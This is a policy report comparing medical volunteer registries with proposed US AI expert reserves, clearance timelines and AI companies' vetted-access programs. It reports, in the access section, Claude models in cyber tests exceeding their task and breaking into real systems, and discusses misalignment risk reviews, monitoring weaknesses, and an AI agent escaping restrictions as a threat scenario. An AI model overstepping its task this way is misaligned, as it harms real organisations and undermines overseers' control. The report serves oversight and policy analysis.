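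GAO then questioned the leaders of the units it had visited. Of the 21 who replied, 11 said their counts for those years were wrong and 16 had not reported every quarter during the previous year. Twelve hadn't known they were supposed to. ASPR's regional staff should have caught some of this in their annual reviews of each unit, but they had not always done those reviews.

GAO did not publish a national total because it judged the data too unreliable. That casts doubt on the Corps's current figure of more than 270,000 members, which comes from the same kind of reporting. In February 2025, ASPR introduced a new way for units to confirm their numbers, but GAO wanted documentation before it would consider the problem solved.

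An outdated count of volunteers undermines planning, even if their licences are current. In the invented example, the state knew that it was starting with 10,000 people. If a unit still reports 2,000 members but has only 220, an estimate based on its count would be about nine times too high, even if every percentage applied after that were right.

### Volunteers counted on twice

The main objection to relying on registered health workers is that their own employers may need them in the same disaster. If a nurse leaves one overcrowded hospital to volunteer in another, the total number of nurses available stays the same.

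Israel saw an extreme version of this in October 2023, when the army called up about 360,000 reservists after the Hamas attacks. They included many physicians whom the hospitals had also been counting on. Some hospital departments, such as neurosurgery and anaesthesiology, lost up to a third of their staff while the hospitals were receiving more than 2,200 wounded people, according to Mendlovic, Keynan and colleagues (2026), in *The implementation of a national registry for international medical volunteers*.

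Two emergencies can also need the same volunteers at once. When Hurricane Douglas threatened Hawaii in 2020, some requests for Medical Reserve Corps volunteers were hard to fill because members were already working on Covid-19. Leaders staffed the pandemic work first, then sent people to shelters.

Most disasters are local. A hurricane in Louisiana doesn't fill hospitals in Maryland, so a Maryland nurse who travels to Louisiana adds to the staff where patients need them. Some skilled people are also free wherever they live, because they are retired, work part-time or have jobs outside patient care. Even the pandemic freed some staff at first, when clinics closed and routine treatment stopped. Spetz's explanation for the decline of California's corps supports this, since many potential members became unavailable when their ordinary jobs came back.

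Israel applied the same reasoning on a larger scale by recruiting physicians from abroad, whose own hospitals were not at war. Its health ministry had spent 18 months designing the system for an earthquake but had not recruited anyone when it opened a registration form on 9 October 2023. By August 2025 it had enrolled 7,032 physicians from more than 50 countries, 59 per cent of them from the United States.

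Even this pool supplied only 453 physicians, or 6 per cent. The percentage is low partly because the registry held far more physicians than hospitals needed, and hospitals asked for particular specialties. They took about 20 per cent of the general and trauma surgeons and 17 per cent of the emergency physicians, but only 2 per cent of the family doctors. Mendlovic and colleagues judge the program a success, although several of them work for the ministry that runs it. They acknowledge that hospital staff had to spend time during the crisis helping the newcomers with Hebrew, computer systems and local procedures.

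The reply is weakest when an emergency affects everyone at once. By the winter of 2020, no state was quiet enough to lend nurses. Retired people had no hospital jobs to leave, but they were at greater risk from the virus, and some units told GAO that older members stayed away for that reason. A registry for such an emergency needs to exclude people whose employers will need them, or at least count them separately, because otherwise a longer list just means more people counted both as volunteers and as staff at their regular jobs.

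### Speed, numbers and safety

The case that registries save time rests mainly on the judgement of people who ran deployments. Organisers of Malaysia's pandemic response write in *Workforce Mobilization From the National Institutes of Health* that the lack of a medical volunteer registry slowed them at first. They took a long time to screen the many volunteers and telephone those they had chosen. Their first-hand account is credible, but they don't estimate how much time a registry would have saved. New York's experience suggests that the saving can be small when a database checks licences automatically and hospitals are slow to place people. Early checking probably saves the most time when thousands volunteer at once, officials must check them by hand and hosts are ready to take them immediately, but nobody has measured the saving.

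The evidence on how many volunteers will come is better, but discouraging. Vermont's drills and Mississippi's survey suggest that a state should expect 15 to 22 per cent of its registered volunteers, and fewer once it counts only those with the skills it needs. Two small states can't settle the figure for the whole country, and neither result comes from a real disaster. But nothing in the records of New York, California or Israel suggests that planners could safely assume much more. Advance checking doesn't make volunteers more available, though a governor could learn from it in March that the state has 5,000 qualified volunteers instead of 93,000 names, and might then call the staffing agencies earlier.

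California's figures show that checks are worth doing for safety. Two-thirds of the people who offered to help lacked a valid licence, and the state found this out before sending anyone to patients. Most were probably not impostors, since the governor had appealed to medical and administrative assistants as well as to doctors and nurses, and some others had presumably retired. But California ran these checks during the emergency. Checking in advance would be safer only if the alternative were a rushed check or none at all, which is a real danger when the power is out or a hospital is desperate for staff.

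It is also unknown whether checked volunteers harm fewer patients. Israel might have been a good place to find out, because its ministry waived the licensing examination and the usual observation period but still confirmed each physician's licence, rejected those whose records it could not verify remotely, and required a local department head to supervise the rest. Mendlovic and colleagues report where these physicians worked and in which specialties, but give no figures on how their patients fared.

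## The AI reserves proposed and begun since 2025

The US government is still setting up an AI reserve, so there are no deployment times to measure yet. So far there is a detailed proposal from November 2025, an order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, and a draft recruitment site that officials published by mistake on 1 December.

### Why the government would need outsiders

The proposal comes from the Institute for Law & AI, which thought an AI crisis could plausibly hit the United States within two to five years. A hostile group might use an advanced model to speed up cyberattacks or create a biological threat. Someone might trigger a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, or an AI agent might escape its restrictions and spread across networks. The institute expected the government to need outside specialists within days or weeks of such an event.

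The government has some suitable people, for example at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories, but the institute judged these teams too small to handle a major crisis. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on AI safety and security. Other experts work at universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. Federal pay limits make it difficult for the government to hire more of these experts permanently, and a specialist who leaves the companies building the newest models may soon fall behind.

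Agencies already have faster ways to bring in outsiders for a while, but each has a drawback:

- An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the outside employer share the cost. For-profit companies can't take part, which rules out the leading AI developers.
- An agency can appoint an expert or consultant from a company, but the appointee may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do.
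- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the usual competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work. It has no way to share the cost with an employer, so a well-paid researcher may lose a lot of income.

These routes routinely take three to six months. Issuing a badge and a computer and opening access to files also normally takes a few weeks. Hiring teams may struggle to pick the right people, because many teams know little about AI and some highly skilled researchers lack the advanced degrees that agencies look for. The institute listed the skills a crisis might require, from removing hidden flaws in a model to securing data centres. An agency could use the list to decide whom to look for, but would still need another way to check whether an applicant has the skills.

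### The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

The institute's main proposal is a program office inside an existing agency that would recruit experts by skill, obtain their clearances and train them before any crisis. Recruits would come from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres, and independent researchers could also join. They would keep their ordinary jobs between emergencies.

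When called up, reservists would become special government employees, a US legal status for temporary advisers who work up to 130 days a year. The government could pay them at ordinary civil service rates, or Congress could authorise a capped stipend or higher pay. Even the higher rates would probably be less than AI companies pay, so the institute wants employers to make up the difference as far as the law allows.

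Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers generally have to take them back. The chapter on the corps doesn't explain how Congress would extend this to AI experts. Protection from dismissal would help a researcher whose employer was reluctant to release her, but wouldn't make the employer more willing. The institute expects companies to resist lending people in a crisis, when they would need those people themselves.

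Former officials warned the institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because their members come from different organisations and have rarely worked together. The proposal therefore includes regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies would work through a simulated crisis and then discuss what went wrong. The government could hold these exercises alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

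The institute did not settle on a home for the corps. It compared four:

| Possible home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige, and experience of hosting technical teams | Little capacity to run operations, and priorities that change with the president |
| Department of Energy | Many scientists, and long experience of working with universities and industry | Emergency response is not its main job |
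| Department of Homeland Security | Legal powers over emergencies and cybersecurity, and an existing surge force | Other priorities, and a poor reputation among some researchers |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Home of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which knows the subject | Few resources and little experience of crises |

Several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute that they would be less likely to join a program run by Homeland Security because they disliked its bureaucracy and some of its work. So although the department has the most relevant legal powers, it might attract the fewest recruits.

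Congress could create the corps by law, which the institute prefers because only Congress can offer real flexibility on pay. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could act sooner by creating a new hiring route under Schedule A. Either way, the corps would need money from Congress.

The institute borrowed from several existing programs, but the chapter on the corps doesn't mention health volunteers. Pay and job protection are modeled on those of the military reserves. The legal authority could be modeled on that of Homeland Security's Surge Capacity Force, which sends federal employees from their usual offices to help in disasters. Because those employees already work for the government, the force is a poor guide to checking outsiders. A better precedent is the Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange, which places company employees in the department for short periods.

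The government could also put experts on retainer through contracts, as its disaster agency does for goods and services. Contractors are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, and their companies earn money from the work. But contractors still need clearances and may not direct federal staff or make the government's decisions. The institute thought contracts would supply only some of the experts needed.

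### One paragraph in a presidential memorandum

The government's own plan began with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM had to coordinate with Homeland Security and consult the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others.

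OPM could have met that deadline by starting to plan. The memorandum leaves out almost everything the institute had tried to settle, including clearances, pay, legal status, job protection and exercises. It also makes the work depend on available funds.

The memorandum also doesn't limit the reserve to emergencies. Reservists are to support federal work on AI and national security "as needed", which could mean advising on a routine purchase. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the phrase in any of its published orders. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may give the reserve a clearer task.

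Another paragraph of the memorandum directs the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting company staff. If the government helped vet people who later joined the reserve, it could presumably clear them with less work, although the memorandum doesn't connect the two provisions.

OPM was not among the four homes the institute considered for a reserve. OPM has extensive hiring expertise but doesn't respond to cyberattacks, so another department would have to direct the reservists. OPM also runs a separate two-year program, the Tech Force, which had placed about 500 engineers in agencies by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). These engineers would already be in government when a crisis began, so the case for adding a reserve is strongest for scarce specialists who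 wouldn't leave their jobs for two years.

### The recruitment site of 1 December

On 1 December OPM briefly put a draft recruitment site for the reserve online. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) describes them at second hand. According to a notice on the article, Wolfram may have used AI to prepare it, so the article's exact wording is weaker evidence than the site itself would be.

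The draft was an appeal to private-sector technology workers to join an on-call force. They would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, helping officials understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail" and what that means for critical systems. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected Trump's order. By December, therefore, OPM had gone beyond early planning but had not opened recruitment.

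| | Institute's proposal | June memorandum | Draft site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and elsewhere | Experts outside government | Private-sector technology workers who are US citizens |
| Clearance | The government would arrange it in advance | Not mentioned | Required |
| Legal status | Special government employee | Not mentioned | Probably special government employee |
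| When they would serve | In AI-related crises | "As needed" | In emergencies |
| Whom they would help | Agencies across the government | Federal national security work | The Defense Department |
| Conflicts of interest | Information barriers and waivers, prepared in advance | Not mentioned | No advice on matters tied to their own employer, with other rules unfinished |

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected that the government needs more than a "band aid" of temporary advisers. Part-time volunteers can't do much if an agency has no skilled staff of its own to spot weaknesses. Wolfram reports that the administration had pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, and that more than a thousand people had left CISA, the government's main cybersecurity agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective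 hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that CISA was trying to rebuild in September and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance.

The institute would probably agree with much of this. It presented surge hiring as an addition to permanent staff, and its first recommendation was for agencies to list the AI experts they already employ. Its argument for a reserve is that even a well-staffed agency couldn't keep every specialist it might need.

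### Whether applicants must already hold a clearance

Wolfram writes that applicants must be US citizens "with security clearances". The phrase most naturally means that they need a clearance when they apply, but it could also mean that they must obtain one before serving. OPM may change the draft before it opens recruitment.

If the natural reading is right, OPM's reserve would select people whom the government has already checked. The institute's program office would instead find suitable experts for its corps first and then have them cleared. Suppose one engineer works on classified projects for a defence contractor, while another has spent five years looking for dangerous behaviour in new models at an AI company. OPM's reserve would accept the first and reject the second, even though the second may be far more useful in an AI crisis. She has never needed a clearance, and she can't get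 one on her own because an agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor her.

People who used to have clearances might not qualify either. Contractors generally need a new clearance after more than 24 months without access to classified information.

Requiring citizenship excludes many more. Immigrants make up a large share of the top AI researchers in the United States, and non-citizens can't hold a clearance, although the government can sometimes give them limited access to classified information. The institute's proposal didn't cover non-citizens, so its corps would have the same gap. Agencies also often reject people who have used illegal drugs in the past year, including marijuana in states that allow it. The institute thought this could discourage applicants from places such as Silicon Valley.

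OPM could fill the reserve quickly and avoid paying for new investigations by taking only people who already have clearances. The savings would be modest. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 new reservists would cost roughly $1 million. Clearing them would also add little work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026) lists 142,800 Top Secret investigations in DCSA's caseload, and 500 reservists would add less than half of one per cent.

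A clearance also doesn't show that someone understands AI, so OPM would still need a way to judge skill. And it covers only government secrets, while AI companies decide for themselves who may use their restricted models.

### Conflicts of interest

According to the draft site, reservists would probably be special government employees, the status the institute recommended. The status is attractive mainly because an outside employer can keep paying a reservist for time spent working for the government, which the law generally forbids for ordinary federal employees. If an unexpectedly long crisis requires a reservist to work more than 130 days in a 365-day period, she keeps the status until that period ends.

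The status relaxes only some of the ethics rules. Many AI researchers receive part of their pay in shares or share options, whose value could rise or fall with the decisions they help the government make. Federal employees can often remove such a conflict by selling, but few people would give up a large shareholding for two weeks of public service. Restrictions on their later work can also last much longer than the service.

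Officials said that reservists would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude the people who know most about the problem. If someone stole an AI company's model, the company's engineers would understand the model best, but they couldn't advise on the theft as reservists. The company could still send them to help as its representatives, which might limit the loss.

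The rule also allows an engineer from a competing company to advise on the theft, even though her employer might win customers if the government concluded that the first company's security was poor. According to the draft, OPM was still "working with federal ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules for the reserve", so it may yet deal with this.

The institute argued that short-term service carries less risk than longer appointments, because reservists would mostly solve technical problems and leave policy to others. That argument fits an engineer who removes a hidden flaw from a model better than it fits the job described on the draft site, because someone who tells the Defense Department which models are reliable could influence which company wins its next contract.

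Dan Meyer, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, said that using outside advisers in this way "has been tried, and it has been difficult". Unpaid advisers face strict rules too. A well-known precedent is Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, whose use of special government employees drew heavy scrutiny over ethics.

The institute suggests that ethics lawyers work through these questions before a crisis. They could design barriers that keep a reservist away from information about her employer or its competitors, and decide when to grant a waiver. But some conflicts will depend on which company's model is involved, and nobody can know that beforehand.

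### How long a clearance takes

Clearances have become much faster over the past year. The latest figures, for April to June, come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting, includes Secret clearances among its moderate-risk cases and Top Secret clearances among its high-risk cases.

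| Average time, April to June 2026 | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | 11 days | 24 days |
| Investigation, fastest 90% of cases | 49 days | 67 days |
| Investigation, all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

For high-risk cases, the whole process took 220 days in July to September 2025 and now takes less than five months. The institute's estimate was at least six months and often a year or more, but that was for Top Secret clearances with access to specially protected intelligence, which requires a further approval, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

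An expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 1 December 2026 would receive it in late April 2027 at the projected average processing time, or by mid-February if the council met its target. Either wait is fine if she is joining a reserve, but far too long if she is needed to respond to an attack that began in December.

The shortest times in official announcements cover only part of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's earlier *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) put average investigation times at 44 days for Secret clearances and 57 for Top Secret by the end of March, the fastest in over a decade. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases and the time spent collecting an applicant's forms and deciding the case after the investigation.

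The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on forms, fingerprints and a few revealing record checks. Only about half of agencies had supplied data for the previous quarter, so the true share could differ. Starting work doesn't guarantee access to secrets. An interim clearance lets a person begin sensitive work before the investigation ends, but the institute found that some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that they are of little use.

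#### How far to trust the figures

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO checked 305 official statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 63 per cent were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the figures on processing times, 86 per cent were inaccurate, mostly because officials had used the wrong method of calculation. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the clearance process look faster than it was.

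Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards. The fall from 220 days to 146 is therefore probably real. The old errors made the times for earlier years look too short, so if anything they would hide an improvement.

The council warns that investigations could slow down again. DCSA's backlog of initial investigations fell to about 100,000 cases in January 2026, the lowest ever. By June it had risen to 121,000 according to the council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its supplement, which may count more kinds of case. The council blames the rise on new requests from the military and other agencies, and on a growing number of alerts about people who already have clearances.

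### AI in background checks

A DCSA official said in June that AI was cutting work on background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The agency uses AI to make what the official called "little tiny decisions", then passes the results to a person.

AI may well have cut particular steps to hours, but whole investigations still took about two to three months on average that quarter, and DCSA's figures don't separate AI's effect from those of other reforms. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant's friends, neighbours and former colleagues, and faster software doesn't make those people easier to reach.

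By June, 39 of 68 agencies were already using a simpler automated system that decides uncomplicated cases without a manual review. The council credits it with getting people to work weeks sooner. Paperwork also causes delays. Investigators send back 2.9 per cent of cases because of problems such as missing fingerprints, and each case takes an average of 12.5 days to fix.

The larger computer system meant to support all this is years late. According to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), the Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but was still working on it in February 2026.

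### Using one agency's clearance at another

A reserve of already cleared people depends on agencies accepting one another's clearance decisions. They are supposed to, but an expert told the institute that people can wait weeks or months when they move between agencies, even for a job that needs the same clearance or a lower one. Agencies differ in how they review cases and in how much past drug use they tolerate. Another expert thought contractors sometimes had even more trouble than federal employees.

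The wait is much shorter inside the Defense Department, where accepting an existing clearance took up to two days from April to June, according to the council's supplement. If reservists advised only that department, as proposed on the draft site, an engineer it had already cleared might face almost no delay.

Reservists would work elsewhere in other emergencies. The Department of Energy, for example, might need the same engineer after an attack on the power grid. The council has no figures for moves between departments but plans to measure them once the delayed computer system can supply the data. GAO reported in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, didn't have reliable data on how often agencies accepted one another's clearance decisions.

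## How outsiders are given access to restricted AI systems

A reservist with a security clearance would still need an AI company's permission to use its restricted models or see its internal records. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for security researchers who need a less restricted model. AI companies also make separate agreements with a few testing organisations that need to see much more.

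### What an outsider might need

| Material | Why an expert might need it | What misuse or a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | To test it before the public can use it | Give attackers abilities that nobody has prepared for |
| A model with reduced safeguards | To learn what it can really do, or to do security work that the public version blocks | Help someone attack a computer network, or let the model do damage itself |
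| Internal records of a model's behaviour | To find out what happened when it misbehaved | Expose private data or gaps in the company's monitoring |
| An unpublished risk report | To judge the company's safety claims on fuller evidence | Help attackers, or help rivals build stronger models |
| Model weights | To reproduce a test exactly or study how the model works | Let a thief run the model for good, with no safeguards |

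The company that built the model controls all of these forms of access. Even government testers need its permission. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI chose to give the American and British testing institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of its restricted models.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. A company can close the account of someone who misuses a model over the internet, but it can't take back stolen weights. Outsiders do many tests without access to the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights.

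In the best-documented accidents of 2026, the models themselves did the damage. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. A configuration error had left the partner's test environment connected to the internet.

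None of these accounts lists a tester's false credentials as a cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Inspecting the testers' test networks might have helped, but checking their careers more closely would not have.

Outside organisations can also leak what a company shows them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had two near-misses this year. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive.

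### Anthropic's program for security researchers

Anthropic's public models help with everyday security work, such as fixing known flaws, but they may block a researcher who wants to analyse malware or prove that a flaw is exploitable. Criminals might make the same requests, so the company relaxes these limits only for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. (A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.)

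| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, and building tools for them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | None |

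Individuals who apply for Defense access need a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. The instructions for this tier don't ask for a certificate or degree, so Anthropic confirms who applicants are but seems to rely largely on their own account of what they do. Approval can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026) describes one researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

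For Red Team access, Anthropic checks the employer. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, membership of an international body for incident response teams, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers certified in this kind of work, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house red team must document its company's security program and the team's skill. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry or on the issuer's website, which is primary source verification, although Anthropic doesn't use the term. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

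The two upper tiers also require background checks, but the organisation only has to attest that it has them in place. Anthropic therefore relies on the employer to look for reasons to distrust a tester.

The US government helps Anthropic review every new application for Specialized access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Members of Project Glasswing didn't have to go through this process for current models. Anthropic gave this small group of organisations its most capable model in April (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic, 2026). Newer models in the same Mythos series are now open to approved individuals as well.

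Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of its line of business, because nobody can confirm what it does, or because a government might force it to hand over its access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The draft rules for the government's AI reserve favour people who already have clearances, many of whom work for defence contractors. These contractors may find it harder than other companies to get Anthropic's approval.

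Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent research, such as reporting flaws for a reward. Security work for a client needs separate approval, which takes about a week. A researcher with Defense access therefore probably couldn't use it straight away to help a government department under attack. The department could get its own approval and add her as a user, but in the upper tiers it can add only members of the team named in its application. It would have to add reservists to that team before the emergency.

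Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so it can watch for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their own identity, and companies apply on behalf of a team.

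Individuals have to show government identification and pass checks similar to those banks make on new customers. Since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Accounts without one go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI asks organisations applying for *Trusted Access for Cyber* who they are, what relationship they have with OpenAI and how they plan to use the models. Applicants must agree to answer more questions before and after they get access. OpenAI acknowledges on the application form that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

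Users who pass the checks get a model that refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in the spring, could also examine compiled software for malware and weaknesses without the source code, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

If somebody breaks the program's rules using an organisation's login and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally accept this term, and sets additional terms for governments. By contrast, a hospital that accepts a volunteer may have to pay for her mistakes.

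### Biology and safety research

Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards on in every tier of the cyber program, so an expert approved to investigate malware would still face the usual limits when asking about human viruses.

Anthropic has given some outside testers access by invitation. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that paid people to test the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers from an earlier round took part, and newcomers could apply for an invitation if they had experience with such testing or had shown they could find weaknesses in language models. The company also works directly with SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

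Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, these filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations with its models, so contractors got past them without applying to any program. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. Careful checks on outside applicants do less good if a company gives its own contractors access with fewer safeguards.

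### METR's review of a confidential risk report

A researcher checking a company's safety claims needs more access than a model with fewer restrictions provides. METR's work at Anthropic is the best public example of such access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, up from very low in February. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that judgement.

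#### What METR saw in October

Anthropic let METR read its internal version of the report. METR based its review on that document alone, so it couldn't check the claims against the underlying records or question the staff who wrote them. It called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the review or stop its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

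METR had access to more information in some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied full and redacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March.

The October reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities, and less to its safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

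The private material particularly affected the outside reviewers' view of Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would probably have reached the same overall rating but trusted the monitoring too much.

#### Closer access, and more redactions

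METR already had much closer access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

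Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk staff do. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

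The private report again contained information that Anthropic had not released. The company had publicly described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

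METR could publish less of what it learned this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

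Preparing for METR's access also led Anthropic to a break-in it had missed. Its search of about 141,000 test records had found three of the four break-ins at its outside partner's tests. The company discovered the fourth in August, while collecting records to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

#### Two objections

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The terms announced in October answer part of this, since Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the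 examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there by invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply check a company against an accepted standard. Publishing everything isn't a good answer, because some evidence could help attackers or rivals, but Cotra's argument is a reason to keep redactions narrow. They can be extensive, as in the November assessment, where most of the best evidence is missing.

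### Company tiers and ESAR-VHP levels

An ESAR-VHP level records what a state has confirmed about a health worker, and any hospital can use it. Anthropic's tiers are more like hospital privileges, because each tier is Anthropic's permission to do certain kinds of work on its own systems.

| | ESAR-VHP level | Anthropic tier |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it describes | One volunteer | One person in the Defense tier, or a whole organisation |
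| What decides it | Her licence, and proof of where she works | The work, the applicant's evidence and its computer security |
| Proof of identity | Name and date of birth, matched to a licence | Photo identification, sometimes with a live selfie |
| What happens later | The state rechecks her credentials | Anthropic can monitor what users do |
| Where it counts | In every state, as a description of what was checked | Only at Anthropic |

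Both systems favour people with an employer. An independent security researcher can't get beyond Defense access, however skilled she is, just as a licensed nurse stays at Level 3 until someone confirms her current job. This could matter in an AI emergency because some good researchers work alone.

Anthropic checks identity more carefully than the health registries do, but may know less about an individual's competence. Even a Level 3 nurse has satisfied a licensing board, while an individual with Defense access may have only proved her identity and described her work. Anthropic can partly make up for this by monitoring her use of the model, much as a hospital supervises a new volunteer.

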